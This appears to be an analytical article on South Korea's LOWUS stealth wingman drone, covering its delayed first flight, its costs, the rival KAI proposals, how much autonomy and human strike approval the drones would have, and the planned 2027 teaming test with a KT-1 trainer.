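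No report of a first flight by LOWUS appears to have come out by early December 2026. *韩国无人机作战体系加速成形* (刘, 2026), a survey of South Korean drone programmes published in the Chinese military press on 13 November, mentioned no such flight. LOWUS may still have flown unannounced, since ADD did not make Kaori-X public until five years after its first flight.

The delay leaves less time for testing before the first teaming flight, which the developers still plan for 2027, the year the project is due to end. Before they fly the aircraft near a piloted one, they need to establish that it flies safely across its range of speeds and altitudes. They also want to measure its radar cross-section. A first flight at the end of 2025 would have left at least a year for these tests, but much of that time has gone.

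### From demonstrator to service aircraft

Korean Air calls the present demonstrator Block 1. Lee told FlightGlobal that Block 2, the version South Korea would buy, would be somewhat larger and carry weapons inside the fuselage. Korean Air expects Block 1 to end in 2027. Development of Block 2 could then start in 2028 and take about four years, hence the company's estimate of 2032. Lee acknowledged that the government had not given a date.

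Four years is short compared with other recent South Korean aircraft programs. The KF-21 took more than ten years to develop and the MUAV took fourteen. Korean Air could be quicker because it would start with a flying demonstrator and a drone needs no cockpit or ejection seat. But a larger fuselage with weapons bays is partly a new design, so its builders would have to measure its radar cross-section again and test that weapons fall cleanly from the bays. If the drone is also much heavier, 5,500 pounds of thrust may be too little.

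The research contract for interchangeable sensors also creates a timing problem, because it ends in May 2029, more than a year after work on Block 2 is supposed to start. The designers would have to either leave room for mountings that ADD and Korean Air had not finished developing or change the aircraft later.

Lee said that each LOWUS would cost at most 20% as much as a piloted fighter. FlightGlobal does not specify which fighter he meant, and it is unclear whether the limit includes the sensors, the weapons and a share of the development cost. At 20%, the three or four drones that Korean Air has proposed for each piloted aircraft would together cost 60 to 80% as much as another fighter. Losing five drones would cost as much as losing one fighter, but no pilot would be lost.

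At this price, LOWUS is too expensive to lose routinely. Korean Air has proposed a smaller, expendable companion drone, the KUS-FX, which is 4 metres long and weighs 226 kg. It would scout, jam radars or act as a decoy in the most dangerous areas. The company had finished only the concept design by October 2025.

Korean Air is also looking for other customers. In May 2025 it showed LOWUS at a naval exhibition with changes that would let it operate from a drone carrier, according to Asia Economy's *Korean Air Makes Debut... Showcases Latest UAV Lineup* (2025). Carrier aircraft usually need stronger landing gear and a way to stop on a short deck. Neither prototype is known to have these features, so the naval version seems to be only a proposal.

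South Korea has lent the company 830 million dollars to expand its work on unmanned aircraft and future air transport, according to Aviation Week's *South Korea Backs Korean Air’s Uncrewed Aircraft Expansion Plans* (2026). The loan could pay for factories and development before an order arrives, but it covers much more than LOWUS and does not commit the air force to buying any.

Korean Air will probably have to compete for an order. Trimble, in *South Korean Air Force Commits To CCA Fielding Plan And Competition*, expects Korean Air's family of wingman drones to face a rival concept from KAI. KAI has proposed a drone with a maximum weight of 5,420 kg, only 5% less than LOWUS, according to Kadidal (2025) in *KAI sheds light on domestic CCA concepts*.

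### Which drones for which fighters

The air force's November 2026 plan to pair some fighters with foreign drones and others with domestic ones narrows the market for both companies. The F-35A, F-15K and KF-16 would get foreign drones, 오 reported, which leaves the KF-21 Block 1 and the FA-50 for domestic ones. A likely reason for the split is that South Korea would need American permission and access to American software to connect its own drones to American-made fighters. It has much more freedom with aircraft that KAI designed or helped design.

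오 calls the second group only domestic drones, and it is unclear whether the air force means LOWUS. 刘, writing on the same day, named LOWUS as the stealthier drone that would eventually accompany the two-seat KF-21. That matches the purpose ADD and Korean Air have always given for the aircraft, but 刘 may have treated the choice as settled when the air force has not announced one.

The air force's plan also differs from Korean Air's on which fighters the drones will accompany. Lee expected LOWUS to fly with the KF-21 Block 2 or Block 3, while the air force's plan specifies Block 1. The difference may matter little, because the air force could upgrade its early KF-21s before any drones arrive.

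It does weaken one argument for the drone. TWZ suggested in 2025 that LOWUS could strike ground targets for the first KF-21s, which are mainly for air-to-air combat. But the air force should have KF-21s that can hit ground targets themselves well before 2032. By then, LOWUS would be more useful for scouting and attacking where a fighter with weapons under its wings would be too easy to detect.

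## Who would control the wingman, and how much it would decide itself

When ADD unveiled LOWUS in February 2025, it said the drone would be "autonomously capable" of reconnaissance, electronic warfare and attack. That is hard to reconcile with its other statement that the first teaming test, in 2027, would involve a "piloted aircraft directly controlling" the drone, as Kadidal reported.

A person can control a drone and still leave some decisions to it, because control can be more or less detailed. A pilot might steer it by radio with a stick and throttle, give it a heading, height and speed, or tell it to photograph a bridge and let software choose the route. Army Recognition's *First South Korean Stealth Drone LOWUS Enhances Survivability of KF-21 Fighters* describes something like the last of these, with the drone flying its missions autonomously "under the supervision of a crewed aircraft".

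ADD does not seem to have explained what "directly" means. It may only mean that commands will come from a cockpit rather than a ground station. It probably doesn't mean flying the wingman with a stick and throttle, since hardly anyone could fly two aircraft by hand at once. Korean Air's 2023 promise of "a high level of autonomy", reported by FlightGlobal, is no more specific.

### What the software would have to do

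Autonomy covers several jobs, some much harder than others. ADD has not announced a flight by LOWUS, so all its claims about these jobs still concern ground work or intentions.

The easiest job is keeping the aircraft stable. Flight computers measure how the aircraft is moving, compare that with how it should be moving, and correct the difference many times a second. Modern fighters and the MUAV already depend on this. ADD flew such software on a miniature of its tailless stealth drone, which was harder to stabilise than LOWUS should be. A Korean Air representative told Kadidal that both LOWUS prototypes have the equipment they need to fly.

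Holding formation is harder because the drone also has to know where the other aircraft is. Often, each aircraft works out its position from satellite signals and sends it to the other by radio. At 360 km/h an aircraft covers 10 metres in a tenth of a second, so a position that arrives that late is 10 metres wrong unless the software predicts the movement. An enemy can also jam the satellite signals or the radio. ADD and Korean Air have not published the method LOWUS uses or how close to another aircraft it is meant to fly. A drone scouting far ahead of a fighter would not need to fly close to it for most of a mission.

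Route-planning software has to find a path around hills, other aircraft and air defences, and change it when a new radar switches on. For a stealth aircraft, it should also consider which side of the aircraft faces each radar. Korean Air said in October 2025 that it was developing AI that would let its drones assess situations, according to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter. The company was describing its drones in general, and no test of route planning on LOWUS is publicly known.

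If several drones fly together, a person or software must assign tasks such as scouting and jamming, and reassign them when a drone is shot down. In 2022 Korean Air said its drones would escort a piloted aircraft and also "perform [their] own missions", including surveillance, jamming and precision attack, as Kadidal reported. The company did not say whether the pilot or the software would assign the tasks.

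Target recognition software compares what a camera or radar picks up with examples it has learned from. Decoys, bad weather and unfamiliar viewing angles can mislead it. Korean Air claims target recognition for other products, including a 160 kg loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. For LOWUS, the public claim is only the broader one that it can carry out reconnaissance and attack.

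### Who would approve a shot

An "autonomous" attack could mean that the software flies to the target and aims while a person gives the order to fire, or that nobody intervenes after take-off. ADD did not specify which in its February 2025 statements, as the press reported them. The armed forces may have a rule on this that ADD did not mention.

Whether a person must approve every shot probably won't matter in the 2027 test, but it will matter a great deal for Block 2, the only version that would have internal weapons. If approval is required, an enemy can stop the drone from attacking by jamming its radio link. Letting software fire by itself makes jamming less of a problem, but then no one can step in when it mistakes a bus for a missile launcher.

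An army exercise gives some idea of how South Korea currently divides decisions between people and AI. On 14 October 2026, reconnaissance drones found simulated enemy positions and an AI system recommended weapons, but a battalion commander ordered the mortar and drone strikes, according to Bahk (2026), in *Recon, suicide drones spot targets, strike in Army's future warfare drill*. The air force could well have a person order strikes too, although a fighter pilot may have only seconds to decide.

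Kilho Lee of Korean Air expects South Korea's air force to use its wingmen in broadly the same way as the US Air Force, FlightGlobal reported. Kadidal describes the first American wingmen as "semi-autonomous". Together, these statements make it more likely that a human would decide whether to fire, but Lee was making a prediction, and he works for the manufacturer.

### The 2027 test

Lee said LOWUS will first team with a KT-1, a propeller-driven basic trainer made by KAI. Yang had earlier reported only that the government would supply the piloted aircraft. The KT-1 has two seats, so one person can fly it while the other handles the drone. ADD can probably also fit an experimental radio and control panel to a KT-1 much more easily than to a KF-21.

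Before anyone puts the system in a fighter, the test could show whether a crew in the air can send LOWUS commands, and whether the drone carries them out and sends back information the crew can use. It could also show what happens when the link fails, if ADD chooses to try that.

But the KT-1 trainer is slow and cannot reach 600 km/h in level flight. On the defence forum quoted earlier, Test7 summarised a Korean Air seminar at which the company reportedly gave the drone's top speed as Mach 0.85, its maximum altitude as 40,000 feet (about 12 km) and the working distance between it and the piloted aircraft as 50 km. The figures are unconfirmed but plausible. Mach 0.85 at that altitude is about 900 km/h, so a drone flying straight ahead at full speed would be 50 km ahead of the trainer within ten minutes. It will therefore have to fly slowly or circle for much of the test.

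If the 50 km figure is right, it also limits how well the drone can keep the fighter out of danger. Many long-range anti-aircraft missiles reach well beyond 50 km, so a battery that could hit the drone might also be able to hit the fighter behind it. A better radio on Block 2 could increase the distance.

The test also cannot show that one crew can manage three or four of these drones, because Korean Air has built only two. ADD could add simulated drones, which would test the crew's workload but not the radio network. The test will not show whether a KF-21 can combine the drone's radar picture with its own, since the KT-1 has no radar, or whether a pilot can direct drones while fighting.

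Italy's Leonardo and Turkey's Baykar have already flown this kind of test. They announced in June 2026 that the crew of an M-346 jet trainer had controlled a Kizilelma combat drone in flight. The drone taxied, took off and connected to the trainer autonomously, according to Kington (2026), in *Leonardo, Baykar tout in-flight control of Kizilelma drone from a M-346*. Using a trainer is therefore not a sign that LOWUS is in trouble. But a successful test in 2027 would mainly show that South Korea had caught up with what others had done a year earlier, with a faster trainer.

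### How many drones one crew could manage

Korean Air wants to link each piloted aircraft to three or four LOWUS drones. KAI has a more ambitious plan, in which a KF-21 would lead four wingmen and each wingman would lead several small jet drones called Adaptable Aerial Platforms (AAPs). KAI officials said the wingmen would be expensive too, so the AAPs would fly ahead of them in the most dangerous areas to jam, scout, attack or act as decoys (Kadidal, 2023, *ADEX 2023*).

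The number of AAPs has changed. Defense News reported in 2024 that each wingman would command four, which makes 20 drones for one fighter. At the Farnborough air show in July 2026, KAI showed a formation with eight AAPs in total, according to Shephard Media's *FIA 2026* (2026).

| Proposal | Wingmen per piloted aircraft | Smaller drones | Total drones | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean Air, 2022 | 3 or 4 | None mentioned | 3 or 4 | Kadidal |
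| KAI, 2023 | 4 | 12 to 16 | 16 to 20 | Kadidal |
| KAI, 2024 | 4 | 16 | 20 | Defense News |
| KAI, 2026 | 4 | 8 | 12 | Shephard Media |

These ratios depend on how much attention each drone needs. If each one took ten seconds of the pilot's time every minute, four would take 40 seconds, which is too much for someone who is also flying a fighter. Twenty would take more than three minutes. KAI's arrangement avoids this by having the pilot command only the four wingmen, but software on each wingman must then direct its own group, and the pilot could not check everything the smaller drones were doing. Losing one wingman might also leave four drones without a leader, unless another could take them over.

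A second crew member would help the pilot control the wingman. Defense News reported that the two-seat KF-21 is expected to control drones in its Block 3 version, with either a person or "perhaps artificial intelligence" doing the back-seater's work. KAI has also agreed to research voice control and other ways to reduce the pilot's workload, according to Aviacionline's *KAI to test key technologies for manned and unmanned aerial teaming*.

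KAI's main answer, though, is an AI pilot called KAILOT (reports spell it in several ways). According to 최 (2026), in *[군대가 바뀐다③] 무인기 수백 대, 누가 지휘하나⋯'AI 지휘통제'가 전쟁의 판 바꾼다*, it is meant to analyse the battle as it happens and divide tasks among the drones, so the human pilot can concentrate on tactical decisions. A KAI executive told Defense News in 2024 that AI pilots would eventually take over some of the work of the air operations centre, which sends crews their orders. Douglas Barrie of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, told the same outlet that KAI's plan was possible but that ambition "needs to be realistic". No public flight has come close to testing 12 or 20 drones under one fighter.

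### Where Korean Air's software may come from

Korean Air has a large team working on autonomy for LOWUS, according to FlightGlobal. In August 2025, Korean Air also partnered with Anduril Industries, an American maker of military drones and their software. Australian Defence Magazine's *Korean Air unveils UAVs at ADEX 2025* (2025) links the partnership to Korean Air's work on autonomous missions. Neither company seems to have said that Anduril's software will fly LOWUS.

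In June 2026, at a technology fair in Seoul, Korean Air showed the first public footage of a test flight by an "AI unmanned aircraft" it is developing with Anduril. The footage almost certainly doesn't show the missing first flight of LOWUS, because Financial News' *Korean Air teams up with U.S. Anduril to launch AI unmanned aircraft* (2026) lists the stealth drones separately from the aircraft in the footage. It more likely shows something related to the KUS-FX, the small expendable drone. Lee said in October 2025 that Korean Air was discussing its launcher with Anduril and hoped to demonstrate it to the air force in the third quarter of 2026. The footage is evidence that the partners have flown something, but the newspaper doesn't specify what the software did during the flight.

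American software could also bring back the foreign export controls that DAPA hopes to escape with Korean engines.

The best public evidence of Korean Air's own software comes from much smaller aircraft. On 16 September 2026 the company flew 22 drones at a defence ministry event at the Seungjin training range in Pocheon, near the North Korean border. Two scouts found the threats with automatic target recognition. Ten drones then manoeuvred sharply to distract the air defences, and the last ten dived vertically onto the targets. Korean Air said they hit without error and that the system lets one operator control many drones (함, 2026, *대한항공, 독자 개발 'AI 군집 드론' 비행·동시타격 시연 성공*).

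This was a real flight in front of an outside audience, and it included two of the harder tasks, recognising targets and coordinating a group. But 함's account comes from the company and leaves out details that would show how hard they were. If the drones were given the targets' rough locations and appearance beforehand, the scouts' job was easy. If Korean Air fixed each drone's role before take-off, the software did not have to divide up the work. It is also unclear whether an operator approved the dives.

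Korean Air described the September technology as its own. Three months earlier, it had said it was working on autonomous swarms with Pablo Air, a South Korean drone company, so some of the work may be shared. Moving the software to LOWUS would take a lot of work because a 5.7-tonne jet flies much faster than a small drone, turns in a much wider circle, and cannot stop or land in a field when something goes wrong.

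### KAI's AI pilot and the FA-50 flight

KAI has demonstrated more with jet-powered drones than Korean Air has. Kadidal (2025) reported in *LIMA 2025* that KAI began flying a small-scale AAP in 2024 and planned to fly a full-sized one by September 2025. 刘 reported that the full-sized drone first flew in October 2025, weighs 150 kg and can reach 790 km/h.

To train KAILOT, KAI bought 9.87% of GenGenAI, a Seoul company that uses generative AI to produce military training data (Kadidal, *KAI collaborates with companies to develop AI pilot for UAVs*). Artificial data is useful because South Korea has few recordings of real air combat. But software trained against a simulated enemy may be unprepared for a real one that behaves differently.

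FlightGlobal's *KAI tests autonomous aerial platform with AI pilot system* reports that KAI has since flown an AAP with the AI pilot in control and demonstrated that it could avoid threats and engage targets. "Engaging" a target in a test may only mean flying to a position from which the drone could attack. This is still stronger evidence of autonomy in a jet than anything Korean Air has published about LOWUS.

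In November 2026 刘 reported in a Chinese military newspaper that KAI had flown an AAP in formation with an FA-50 for the first time. The two aircraft flew 9 to 30 metres apart for about 20 minutes, at a height of about 2,100 metres and a speed of about 360 km/h. The article cites a KAI announcement and prints a photograph of the aircraft together. The distances and height are also close to round numbers in feet (30, 100 and 7,000), which a Korean test team would use. The flight very probably happened, but the details are less certain without KAI's own statement or Korean coverage to check them against.

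刘 notes that the AAP carries KAILOT but does not say whether KAILOT was flying it. A remote operator could have been in control, although the delay in a video link would make it risky to hold a drone 9 metres from a piloted jet. The drone may instead have flown a steady programmed course while the FA-50 pilot stayed close to it, which pilots are trained to do and which would be a sensible way to start. In that case, the flight showed that the drone was predictable enough to fly beside, but not that software could hold formation on a manoeuvring fighter.

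The pilot probably did not command the drone either. According to 刘, the tests have three stages, and flying in formation completed the first. In the second, pilots are to command the drone from the air. That stage begins with another formation flight in December 2026 and is supposed to lead to flights with at least four drones within three years. No report of the December flight seems to have appeared by 5 December. If all goes to plan, KAI will put a drone under a fighter crew's command before LOWUS flies with its trainer.

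American companies are further ahead. In November 2026, wingman drones built for the US Air Force flew in formation and practised long-range air combat tactics for the first time (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). The drones used Hivemind, software from Shield AI, which does not build the aircraft.

South Korea could also end up buying the drone and its software from different companies. According to 刘, the third stage of the tests moves the teaming technology to the two-seat KF-21 and pairs that fighter with LOWUS. KAI is testing that technology on its own AAP, so Korean Air would need help from KAI, its main competitor, to connect LOWUS to the fighter. The two companies would have to agree on which commands the crew can send from the cockpit and how much the drone does on its own.
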